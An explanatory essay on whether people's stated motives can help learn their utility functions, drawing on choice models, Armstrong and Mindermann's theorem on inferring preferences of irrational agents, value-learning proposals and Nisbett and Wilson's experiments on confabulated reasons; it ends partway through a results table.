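# Can people's explanations of their own motives be used to learn what they value?

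## What it means to learn a utility function from actions and stated motives

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person wants more. Economists estimate these functions to forecast what people will buy or how they will travel to work. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers estimate them so that a machine can act on what its users want. Both groups usually record a person's choices and look for a function under which those choices would be likely. When the data are sequences of actions, AI researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning.

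One proposal is to ask people after each choice why they made it, then fit the utility function to the choices and the answers together. Each answer is called a self-explanation, and a choice paired with one is an annotated choice. A self-explanation names a motive, which is a consideration that moves a person to choose one thing over another. The proposal depends on self-explanations being accurate. Many psychologists have doubted that they are since Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people may have little ability to report on their own mental processes.

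Stated motives are useful as extra data because choices alone can be misleading. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2015) describes the standard method, which starts with a range of guesses about what a person might want and favours those under which a nearly optimal chooser would have done what the person did. People often fall well short of optimal because they hold false beliefs and plan badly. For example, if a tenant rents a distant flat because she wrongly thinks an express train stops nearby, the method will tend to infer that she does not mind travelling. Asking her why she chose the flat would correct that inference.

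*Normative assumptions*, an essay on how to define human values for a machine, starts from the point that observation alone cannot separate what a person wants from how rationally they pursue it. It then asks, "why not ask… humans?", but humans lie, leave things out and contradict themselves. Filtering out the lies does little to help, because someone has to label them, and those labels are human statements too. Recording people's choices as well at least gives the analyst something else to check their statements against.

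### The weighted sum and the choice formula

Suppose a tenant has to pick between flat A and flat B, which differ only in size and commute. Score each attribute from 0 to 1 across the range on the market, with a higher commute score for a shorter trip. The simplest utility function multiplies each score by an attribute weight, which is how much that attribute counts in her choices, and adds the results:

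utility = (weight on size × size) + (weight on commute × commute)

Let size have a weight of 2 and commute a weight of 1. Flat A is better by 0.5 on size and worse by 0.4 on commute. The difference in utility, d, is then 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4, or 0.6 in A's favour.

She will not pick A every time. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the general rule: take the exponential of each option's utility, and the chance of choosing an option is its share of the total. With two options this reduces to

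chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The chance is about 65% for a d of 0.6, 50% for a d of 0, and about 95% for a d of 3. In a retrospective in Access Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden says he drew on earlier work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce to devise the model. He used it to describe how a population with varied tastes divides among alternatives. When the model is applied to one person's repeated choices, the other 35% at a d of 0.6 reflects whatever the two attributes leave out, such as a passing mood or the order of the viewings.

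The ratio of the weights represents what the tenant wants, and their overall scale represents how consistently she acts on it. If both weights double, to 4 and 2, she makes the same trade-off between space and travel but now picks A 77% of the time. A person explaining their motives can sensibly say that size counts twice as much as commute, but hardly anyone could say that their weight on size is 2.0.

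To estimate the weights, the analyst tries many candidate pairs and keeps the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. These are the fitted weights. The reported weights come from what the tenant says about her own weights. To use both her choices and her statement, the analyst scores each candidate pair by multiplying the probability it gives her choices by the probability it gives her statement. How much the probability of her statement should count depends on how reliable such statements are.

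Learning a utility function from actions and stated motives works only if a utility function is a fair description of the person. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists that assumption among the theses of what it calls the preferentist approach, and argues for going beyond treating preferences as basic. The weighted sum is a stronger assumption, because it can't represent a tenant who minds a long commute only when the flat is small, or one whose weights change from week to week.

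### Four things an explanation may describe

When someone asks a tenant why she chose a flat, her answer may describe what caused that choice, how much weight she gives an attribute across many choices, how she decides, or the value she endorses, meaning what she thinks ought to count. Her answer can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

Suppose she takes B, the smaller flat, on an evening when she has just spent ninety minutes on a stalled train, and says she chose it for the commute. That is a true explanation of this choice, but an analyst who infers from it that she generally ranks commute above size will get many of her other choices wrong. Conversely, "Space matters about twice as much to me as travel" is a correct statement of her weights, but it would be a wrong explanation for taking A if she signed without looking at the floor plan because the agent told her the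 flat would go by noon.

A tenant can also report her priorities correctly but misdescribe how she decides. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, a set of experiments on choices between homes to rent and between films, models three shortcuts that people use in place of the full weighted sum. They may decide on one attribute alone, count every attribute they care about equally, or note which option is ahead on each attribute and ignore by how much. A tenant who truthfully says that size matters most to her might add that she weighs everything up, when in fact she looks only at floor area. The error hardly shows in her choice between flats A and B, since both methods favour A. But if one flat is 0.2 better than the other on size and 0.9 worse on commute, the weighted sum puts d at −0.5 and the chance of her taking the larger flat at 38%, while a tenant who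 looks only at size will still take it.

The experimenters asked about these things separately. Participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, then said which of two strategies was closer to what they had done and which one they thought people *should* use. The first two questions were about a hundred choices taken together, so accurate answers would not show that people can explain any single choice.

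Endorsed values diverge most easily from the weights that guide a person's choices. The tenant may sincerely say that she ought to live near work and see more of her children in the evenings, while size still counts double every time she chooses. Her statement is then wrong about her weights, though it may be an accurate account of what she thinks is good. Whether the utility function should include her weights, her endorsed values or both depends on its purpose. A letting agent forecasting her next move needs the weights, while someone building an assistant to act on her behalf has reason to want both.

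A person's choices cannot establish which of their tendencies they endorse, as an example in *Normative assumptions* shows. In the bias known as anchoring, people offer more for a product after hearing a high number that has nothing to do with it. The essay then describes two hypothetical cases with the same shift in price, one where the vendor flatters or insults the buyer and one where the vendor does so on a public broadcast. It classes the first shift as a bias, the second as something in between and the third as perfectly rational, although the behaviour is identical. No measurements support the two hypothetical cases, but they still show that telling biases from preferences requires a view about what ought to matter, and the obvious way to learn someone's view is to ask them.

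### What counts as accurate enough

A person's explanations of their motives are accurate enough for learning a utility function if adding them to observed choices reduces the error in predicting the person's choices in new situations. A psychologist can instead score the explanations against chance, or against what an outsider could guess from the same observed choices.

A learned utility function must apply to new situations, not just reproduce old choices. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that people care about far more than they could ever show through their actions, so anyone learning their values must predict most of them from a limited sample. He calls this the value generalization problem and proposes inferring some values from others as well as from behaviour.

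Different weights can fit the same choices but predict different choices later. Suppose that in every pair of flats the tenant has seen so far, the larger one was better by 0.5 on size and worse by 0.4 on commute, and that she took it 65% of the time. Weights of 2 on size and 1 on commute fit this record, but so do weights of 1.2 and 0, or 2.8 and 2, because all three give a d of 0.6. If she then chooses between two flats of equal size that differ by 0.5 on commute, the three sets of weights put her chance of taking the one with the better commute at 62%, 50% and 73%. The analyst could not work out which figure is right even from a thousand more choices like the earlier ones.

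If she now says that size counts about twice as much as commute, only the weights 2 and 1 fit both her choices and her report. The proposal is appealing because reports can narrow the possibilities in this way. But suppose those are her true weights and she says, wrongly, that the two attributes count equally. The weights would then have to be 6 and 6 to fit her choices, and the forecast for the new pair would rise to 95%. The correct figure is 62%, and every guess made without her help was much closer to it, so an analyst who takes reports at face value can do worse than one who never asks.

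An accurate report can also be useless if the person's choices already provide the same information. If the tenant had already chosen among flats with many different trade-offs, her choices alone would have been enough to work out the ratio. The test is also unsuitable for judging statements about values that a person endorses but does not act on, since such a statement can be true and still make the forecasts worse.

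### Whether people can know their motives

Alexey Turchin, a writer on AI safety, doubts that a person's statements and choices reflect a single set of values. He lists five sources of information about what someone values: what they say, what they privately think, what they do, the emotions they show, and measurements of their brain. He thinks these sources do not converge, although the idea of learning someone's values assumes that they do. People tend to say what their listeners approve of. Their private thoughts may be franker, but people also deceive themselves. Behaviour reflects habit and chance as well as desire, and opposing wishes can cancel out, as when someone wants a dress, fears the expense and does nothing. Emotional reactions overstate urges that a person has decided to suppress and understate their considered preferences. Most of the brain measurements that might help are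 not yet available.

Part of Turchin's evidence is a 1973 experiment by Darley and Batson. About 10% of seminary students who were hurrying to give a sermon stopped to help a man lying in their path, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. This is a large effect of circumstance on behaviour, but the experiment compares hurried students with unhurried ones and doesn't measure how far one person's statements diverge from that person's choices. Turchin makes a good case that the five sources can disagree, but his examples don't show how often they do or about which motives. He also concludes that values are useful descriptions of people rather than objects in their heads. The proposal can accept this, because it only needs a description that predicts new choices well.

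Philosophers have been more willing to defend self-knowledge. In *On Self-Knowledge of Motives*, Pablo Hubacher Haerle argues that knowing one's motives is difficult but possible. On his account, a motive must have helped cause the action. In an example he takes from Elizabeth Anscombe, someone says they signed a petition because they admire its promoter. If admiration played no part in the signing, the signer is wrong about the motive, however sensible the explanation sounds. A belief about one's motive is knowledge only if it identifies something that helped cause the action and is not true merely by luck.

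Sceptics reply with experiments in which something that subjects never mention, such as an item's position on the right of a display, influences their choices. Hubacher Haerle answers that the sceptical conclusion relies on "the myth of the one true motive", the assumption that each action has exactly one cause. If an action can have several causes, a shopper who says she picked an item because it looked the nicest may be right even though its position influenced her. Both causes may have worked together, or the position may have made the item look nicer, which led her to pick it. He says the same about Timothy Wilson's example of a customer who orders a chicken sandwich because it is healthier, unaware that an earlier encounter with an obese person had made her think about weight. Her explanation is incomplete in the way that all explanations are.

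This is a good argument against treating such experiments as proof that people don't know their own motives. It shows only that reading the shopper's report as true fits the data about as well as a sceptical reading, not that the report is true. Hubacher Haerle also grants that the argument fails for choice blindness, in which people justify an option without noticing that it isn't the one they chose. There he instead questions whether results from such a deceptive setting carry over to ordinary life.

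The more serious problem for anyone fitting a utility function is that Hubacher Haerle's two conditions allow a person to know their motive while naming a cause that barely mattered. If a pleasant hallway nudged the tenant towards B at all, she can cite the hallway and meet both conditions, but an analyst who therefore gives hallways a large weight will forecast badly. Hubacher Haerle considers a third condition, that the factor be a *relevant* one, but is not fully convinced by it. He admits that scepticism looks more plausible with this condition, because position effects predict choices much better than the motives people can put into words. The analyst needs the third condition, even if philosophers may be able to do without it, because a reported weight is a claim about how relevant an attribute was.

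His remaining defence is that subjects in these studies mostly had little time and nobody to talk to. He thinks people outside the laboratory will probably do better because they can question themselves with friends, in a diary or in therapy. This is awkward for the proposal, because a one-line reason typed straight after a choice is close to the kind of report he is least inclined to defend.

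## Theory: what actions leave open and what a report can add

If a reason typed straight after a choice is worth so little, an analyst might do better to skip it and collect more choices. More choices do settle some questions. Suppose a woman buys salad every day in a canteen where salad is both the cheapest lunch and the healthiest. Her choices leave open how she weighs price against health, as with the tenant whose flats all offered the same trade-off, but a more varied menu would settle it. The balance between her two weights is identifiable, meaning that enough data of the right kind would fix it uniquely.

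That reasoning assumes that she buys what she wants. Without that assumption, the same purchases also fit a woman who wants nothing at all, or one who wants to be ill. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no change of menu can settle which description is true of her. They compare this ambiguity with two that researchers already knew about. The first is that adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. This is harmless because the person's ranking of outcomes stays the same. The second is the kind that the salad menu leaves, which data from more situations can resolve. The new ambiguity arises when the person may be irrational in unknown ways, and watching her in more situations does not necessarily reduce it.

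### A person as a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every state of the world. The planner, p, is the process, including all its biases, that turns what she wants into what she does. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is a rule that fixes her action in every state. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour when p(R) = π, where π is the policy she actually follows.

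They then consider the easiest case for the analyst, who already knows the person's whole policy and how the world responds to each action. Watching her for longer would add nothing, so her behaviour cannot reveal whatever the analyst still doesn't know.

It turns out that a great deal remains unknown. Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns the one into the other. The proof takes a line: choose the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. The salad buyer could therefore have any reward function whatsoever, with the planner making up the difference. The same point has a statistical form. The probability of her behaviour under a given reward function is an average over all the planners she might have, weighted by how likely each planner is:

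P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over planners p

Without some prior view of P(p), the analyst cannot compute the sum and has nothing to update with the data. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

Most of the paper explains why Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more belief, does not justify rejecting a planner that ignores its input. Most people would reject such a planner as contrived, and Occam's razor is a natural way to defend that judgment. In other areas of machine learning, the rule does make inference possible despite similar theorems.

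### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Three pairs fit any behaviour at all, as the paper's Lemma 6 establishes. Applied to the salad buyer, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward function and follows her policy | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and buys salad by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever her policy does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake |
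| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever her policy does, 0 for anything else | She hates each thing she does and always picks the worst option |

Nobody would accept these as accounts of a person, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate, but they are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward function produces her policy, so no compatible pair can have a program much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each degenerate pair needs only that program plus a few lines, such as a loop that finds the highest-scoring action, so all three are close to the minimum length. The proof requires a programming language in which those few lines are short, because a language could be designed to give any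 chosen pair a one-character name.

The reversed pair of planner and reward function is more worrying. It is made by negating the true reward function and having the planner negate it again before planning, so the behaviour is identical. A woman who values health and pursues it fairly sensibly is then described as wanting to be ill and making plans that keep failing. This description is barely longer than the true one, so a preference for simplicity can't separate them, and an assistant that settled on the wrong one would work efficiently against what she values.

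Armstrong and Mindermann believe, but have not proved, that the pair a reasonable judge would pick is much more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, Occam's razor would lead the analyst towards a wrong answer. They point out that a reasonable pair has to contain the size of every bias, whereas the degenerate pairs contain no such figures. Anchoring, for instance, is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a reasonable pair must include both sizes. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one.

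Some readers of the paper have replied that the same argument would undermine physics. The history of the universe can also be split into laws and starting conditions in many absurd ways, yet physicists still trust simplicity. A complicated pair might also be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour, in which case the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they contain the program for that behaviour. This reply weakens the conjecture, but it does little to rule out the reversed pair, which is at most a couple of symbols longer than the true one. That is a thin margin for deciding whether someone wants to be well.

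Changing the rule doesn't help much either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs, though for two of them this result needs a mild extra assumption. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it allows hybrids, such as one describing a woman who acts by rote in half of all situations and in the other half wants only to do whatever she does.

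### What a wrong guess can cost

The paper also sets a lower bound on the damage, using a result Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. A plan's regret under a given reward function is the highest total reward any plan could earn minus the total this plan earns. For any plan an assistant follows, there is a reward function under which the plan's regret is at least half the worst possible regret.

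Let R be the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst plans. That gap is the largest possible regret. Nothing the person has done favours R over the reversed function −R, so the assistant can't use their actions to tell which is right. If R is right, the regret of the assistant's plan is the difference between its reward and the best plan's. If −R is right, the worst plan becomes the best, and the regret is the difference between the two plans' rewards under R. The two possible regrets add up to the whole gap, so one of them must be at least half of it. For example, if plans earn between −10 and 10 under R, a plan that earns 4 has a regret of 6 if R is right and 14 if −R is right, and no plan can bring both figures below 10.

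This is a worst case, showing only what behaviour can't rule out. An analyst with sensible beliefs about planners would do much better, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that those beliefs cannot come from the behaviour. They call premises about the planner or the reward function that observation alone cannot support "normative assumptions". They think a few such premises might be enough for an analyst to infer the rest from data. People regularly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they must already share some premises.

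Evans and colleagues show that changing one assumption can reverse what a program infers about a person's preferences from the same actions. Their program infers what a simulated walker wants from her routes to lunch, and it can allow for nearby rewards tempting her more than distant ones. In three walks, she ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. When the program allowed for temptation, it gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, but without temptation it inferred from the same walks that she prefers doughnuts. To check whether it was reasonable to include temptation, the researchers asked 120 people to rate explanations of similar walks. People who saw a walker end up at the doughnut shop rated temptation highest. The support for including temptation therefore came from people's judgments rather than from the walks.

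Every compatible pair yields the same behaviour, so an analyst who already knows the whole policy can forecast lunches without choosing between the pairs. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* likewise treats the search for someone's preferences as a way to find out what to satisfy, not as a way to predict them better. But when the analyst has seen only three walks, the planner matters to the forecast too. If the walker has to order her lunch a day ahead, a woman who gives in to temptation will probably order from the café, while a woman who simply likes doughnuts won't.

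### Whether a report can supply the missing assumption

Asking the salad buyer for her reasons does not get around Theorem 1, because answering is also an action. Her policy covers every state, including the one in which somebody asks her about lunch, and in that state her action is to say "health". The theorem therefore applies to her purchases and answers together, and no number of further answers would rule out any reward function. She would behave the same way if she bought salad and said "health" by rote, or if she wanted to be ill but her planner got everything backwards, so that she chose both the wrong lunch and the wrong answer for that goal.

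A rule about where people's answers come from can exclude many of the possible pairs. For example, the rule "When she names a motive, it is usually the one she acted on" would exclude the reversed pair. *Normative assumptions* builds on a similar rule for regret, which accepts what people say when they say they shouldn't have done something. Regret over a decision is more informative there than regret over how things turned out. If a man says he knew something was a mistake as he did it, he is attributing the fault to his planner, which his purchases could not have shown.

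Relying on such a rule is no worse in principle than relying on choices. An analyst who uses only choices also needs a rule, usually that people choose almost optimally, and that rule is often false too. The two rules may fail in different situations, and if they do, using both would help.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that a person's view of their own rationality can settle the matter, because that view depends on who asks and how. They cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's choices violate the standard axioms of rational choice. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Other studies they cite found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, that the order of survey questions alters what people say about their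 own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. An explanation therefore partly reflects the speaker's culture and the conversation that produced it. These studies show that people's answers vary, but whether they vary too much to be useful has to be measured.

*Normative assumptions* is also sceptical of defining a person's values as whatever a learning system extracts from a large collection of their statements. It argues that such a definition would have some use but would probably fail badly in unusual cases. It proposes first teaching the system to recognise the main emotions and the stories people tell about themselves, and only then applying it to their answers. The essay concedes that recognising emotions still depends on examples labelled by people. Any gain would therefore have to come from asking people about things they judge well, and the essay offers no test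 of whether they do.

A report can also add information about how a person made a decision. An appendix to the theorem paper describes Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to call with a very strong hand. She may want to win his money, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls because they are good, she wants the money. If she takes Bob's confidence as a sign that he will win and calls because her chances are bad, she wants to seduce him. She calls in both cases, but how she reached that decision shows which goal she has.

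An accurate self-explanation would describe that procedure, and it is usually the only description an analyst can get. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that looking inside an agent helps only if the analyst knows that an internal quantity labelled "chance of winning" really stands for the chance of winning. Nobody knows how to check this in general for a brain. A spoken reason is already in words, but it is uncertain whether those words match the procedure.

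### How much one report is worth

Suppose the analyst sets aside the stranger planners and assumes that the salad buyer picks her lunch for an ordinary motive, which is again either price or health. Before hearing from her, the analyst gives each motive a 50% chance. Her purchases don't change those odds, because both motives predict them equally well.

She says "health". What this is worth depends on two rates: how often people like her say "health" when health is the motive, and how often they say it when the motive is price. Let the rates be 80% and 30%, figures invented for the example. The probability that health is the motive is then

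(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55, or 73%

With three independent reports, the analyst cubes each rate, getting 0.512 and 0.027, and the probability that health was the motive rises to 0.512 / 0.539, or 95%. Reports are independent here if each answer is a fresh reading of the motive, with its own chance of error. Such reports are hard to get from one person. She may have decided years ago that people eat salad for their health and have repeated it ever since. Her second and third answers then follow from her first, whatever her motive, so the probability stays at 73%. If this belief would lead her to say "health" just as often when price was the motive, even her first answer gives no evidence about her motive.

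| What the analyst hears | Probability that health is the motive |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| One report of "health" | 73% |
| Three independent reports | 95% |
| Three repetitions of one folk theory | 73% |
| Any number of reports that are equally likely under either motive | 50% |

How much a report adds depends more on the gap between the two rates than on how high the first one is. If someone says "health" 99% of the time when it is true and 95% of the time when it is false, her answer raises the probability only from 50% to 51%. Treating repeated answers as independent can also make an analyst overconfident. One who counts three repetitions of the same answer as three independent reports will be 95% sure when the evidence supports 73% at best and perhaps only 50%.

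Somebody has to measure the two rates. For price against health, researchers can find people whose menus separate the two motives, see which one they follow, and compare that with what they say. The rates can then be used for people like the salad buyer, whose menu never separates the motives, if she resembles the people in the study. No comparable check is available for the strange planners, because any such check compares reports with motives inferred from behaviour, and that inference already assumes a planner. In practice the analyst loses little by assuming that the salad buyer doesn't want to be ill. It is harder to know what to assume about Evans and colleagues' example of a man who smokes every day and says he wants to quit. A model could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values, and his statement is almost the only sign that he values something his smoking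 doesn't show.

### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Armstrong's own plan for getting round the theorem still involves asking people questions, but it treats their answers as evidence of the mental models they use when they think about a choice. He locates preferences in these models. A partial preference compares two imagined situations that differ in only one respect, such as being rich and being poor. The theorem is about behaviour, so it doesn't apply to mental models, which are inside the head. Armstrong accepts that counting them as the person's preferences is itself a normative assumption.

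Armstrong's method starts by collecting many partial preferences and their strengths, mostly by asking short hypothetical questions. He wants the questions short because a long preamble can create the preference it was supposed to detect. The method then groups similar preferences, extends each group to situations the person has never considered, puts everything on one scale and adds it up. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of the others. The result is a single utility function, which Armstrong regards as constructed rather than discovered. He gave this approach a 10% or greater chance of being possible.

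Under this plan, a self-explanation can be useful even if it doesn't identify what caused the choice. If the salad buyer said "health", that would be evidence that she compared a healthy lunch with an unhealthy one, but not necessarily that the comparison led her to choose the salad. She might describe the comparison correctly even if she took the salad because it was nearest the till. Her description may be enough for an assistant that shops on her behalf, but a canteen manager who wants to know what happens when the salad moves to the back needs to know the cause.

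*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* favors Armstrong's plan over most of its rivals but objects that it has too many hand-made parts. In image recognition, researchers spent years designing features by hand, and then much larger models with almost no designed features did better. Much of the difficulty may also lie in the first step, because a system might already need a human-like grasp of what people mean to get from an answer to the mental model behind it. In the discussion that followed, its writer doubted that people can reliably tell a machine what they value by typing, even with prompting, partly because people protect their self-image when the situation in question is remote.

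A commenter there suggested that the system work out every reasonable way to extend the answers it has, construct cases where those extensions conflict, and ask about those cases. Asking the salad buyer "Would you still buy it at twice the price?" separates her two motives by asking for a hypothetical choice instead of a reason. The author replied that people's answers also go wrong once the cases become unfamiliar enough. Neither had data, and their disagreement is partly about scope, since one was thinking of lunches and foreign customs and the other of the long-run future of humanity.

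### Values that may not form a utility function

There may be no right utility function to find. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors argue that a utility function has to rank every pair of outcomes, while people leave some pairs unranked. Their example is someone at serious risk of poverty in a democracy who could move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better, yet not consider them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would make moving the better option, but it may not. The paper cites experiments that found such gaps in practice, and concludes that utility functions are at best approximations.

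A model fitted with the choice formula gives the same result for someone who can't compare two options and picks each half the time as for someone who values them equally. The analyst will then forecast that a small improvement to either option will win that person over. A self-explanation can help here, apart from anything it reveals about weights, because "I couldn't compare them" and "I didn't mind which" call for different forecasts.

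Allowing the utility function to take any form does not solve the problem. A shopper who bought ten apples and then two oranges might have a utility function that gives a score of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to every other. This is the same degenerate pair as in the example of the salad buyer who wants only to do what she does.

Zhi-Xuan and co-authors prefer to model the reasons from which people construct their preferences. They describe a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options under each value separately, trades the values off where possible, and then decides. They suspect that decisions alone give too little information about the values at the first stage, which is a reason to ask people about them. But in a footnote they acknowledge psychological theories on which reasons usually justify an action rather than cause it. They answer that justifications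 are good enough for a system meant to act on grounds that the person would defend.

They also suggest a way to avoid the reversed pair. Resource rationality is the idea that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, so their mistakes are mostly of the kinds such limits would produce. A planner that works out the best action and then does the opposite saves no effort, so an analyst who assumes resource rationality has grounds to think it unlikely. The analyst would also give more weight to choices that people made after long thought. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered using the idea to explain biases as adaptations to some ancestral environment. They thought this would be extremely hard to do, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The co-authors say only that resource rationality may avoid the problem. If it does, it will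 be because it is a normative assumption, and a more plausible one than simplicity.

### Inferring values from other values

A utility function also doesn't record why a person values an outcome. It can record that a woman called Miriam values both being vaccinated and not having the flu, but not that she wants to be vaccinated in order to avoid the flu. This example comes from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), which proposes a way to infer some values from others that depends on keeping these links between values. In its formula, the value of an outcome is its worth in itself plus the difference the person thinks it makes to other outcomes they care about.

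Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 30% to 10%. The vaccine would reduce her expected loss from 3 to 1, so it is worth 2 to her even if she doesn't value vaccination in itself. If she thought she was immune, it would be worth nothing to her. An inverse reinforcement learning model that inferred only a taste for vaccination would wrongly predict that she would get vaccinated even if she thought she was immune, and it would give no reason to expect that she might also buy a thermometer.

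The links also cover situations that nobody has seen the person face. De Font-Reaulx would rather not find a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one there. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, has the same preference, because scorpions threaten health and nearly everyone values health. He thinks the same reasoning applies to unprecedented catastrophes, where statistics on past choices can't help predict what people would prefer.

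Stated motives often supply these links. A salad buyer who says "I buy it because it's healthy" ties salad to health, which suggests that she would stop buying it if she learned that the dressing had more fat in it than the burger. Her purchases alone don't suggest this. One stated motive can therefore improve many forecasts if it is accurate, or spoil them all if it is false. This makes confabulation, a sincere explanation that doesn't describe what produced the choice, a greater risk for an analyst who reasons from value to value than for one who only adjusts a weight.

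The theorem applies to this method too, because the method assumes that people pursue their ends more or less sensibly, which is a claim about the planner. De Font-Reaulx defends this assumption with evidence from neuroscience that people compute expected values, and it is reasonable in the case of vaccines. The assumption also makes every inference depend on what the person believes. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do when a man smokes only because he wrongly thinks smoking is harmless. It could help him smoke, or it could go by what he would want if he knew better. The man's purchases would not reveal his mistaken belief, but his explanation might, for example if he says that cigarettes have never harmed anyone in his family.

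## Experiments that vary an unnoticed cause and ask people for their reasons

A smoker who says that cigarettes have never harmed anyone in his family may be describing a belief that keeps him smoking, or he may have thought of it only because someone asked. Psychologists can test some explanations like this by changing one feature of a situation for some people but not others. If the two groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the feature had an effect. The psychologists also ask participants what influenced them, and participants can be wrong by leaving out a feature that had an effect or by citing one that had none.

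*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews many such experiments and reports several new ones. Critics of self-explanation usually cite it for its claim that people have little or no direct access to their own mental processes. But it also includes a theory of when people get their reasons right, which is less discouraging for anyone fitting a utility function than the paper's reputation suggests.

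### Causes that people missed or imagined

The most famous of these experiments began by accident. Nisbett and Wilson had tried unsuccessfully to vary the smell of some clothes, and noticed that the clothes' position affected people's choices instead. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had played any part. A survey of 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also found that position affected their choices.

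An older experiment shows the same failure in problem-solving. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging and catch it while holding the other, and most people didn't find it on their own. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked past. They then typically solved the problem within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even under persistent questioning. Maier had also found that twirling a weight on a cord didn't help anyone. Some people saw this useless hint before the real one, and all of them credited the useless hint and said the moving cord hadn't helped.

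In the study of a teacher's manner, participants watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions. Most people who saw the warm version found all three attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Both groups denied that how much they liked him overall had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version claimed the reverse, that these three things had made them like him less.

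An analyst who took that explanation at face value would conclude that these people strongly dislike European accents and predict that they would avoid a kind teacher who had one. But the people who saw the warm version liked a kind teacher with a European accent.

People also cite factors that had no effect. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. In another experiment, 90 students watched a documentary, some while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise didn't change their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it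 had lowered at least one rating. Only 27% of the students who watched the film out of focus wrongly said the focus had lowered their ratings.

### Shared theories about causes

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people make these errors because, when asked for a reason, they judge how plausible it is that a given cause would produce a given response, rather than remembering what went on in their minds. They base that judgment largely on theories they share with the people around them. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may have only asked himself why people in general enjoy parties. If he is wrong, it is usually because he applied a theory that may be good in general to an occasion it doesn't fit.

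People will therefore often be right about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the real cause comes readily to mind and is a plausible cause of the response, and when there are few other plausible causes that had no effect. For example, someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will give the correct reason.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this account. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file described her as attractive, listed excellent academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and then said how the features had influenced each judgment. Outsiders who never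 saw the file answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for them.

The table gives the correlations for each judgment, where 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
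| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

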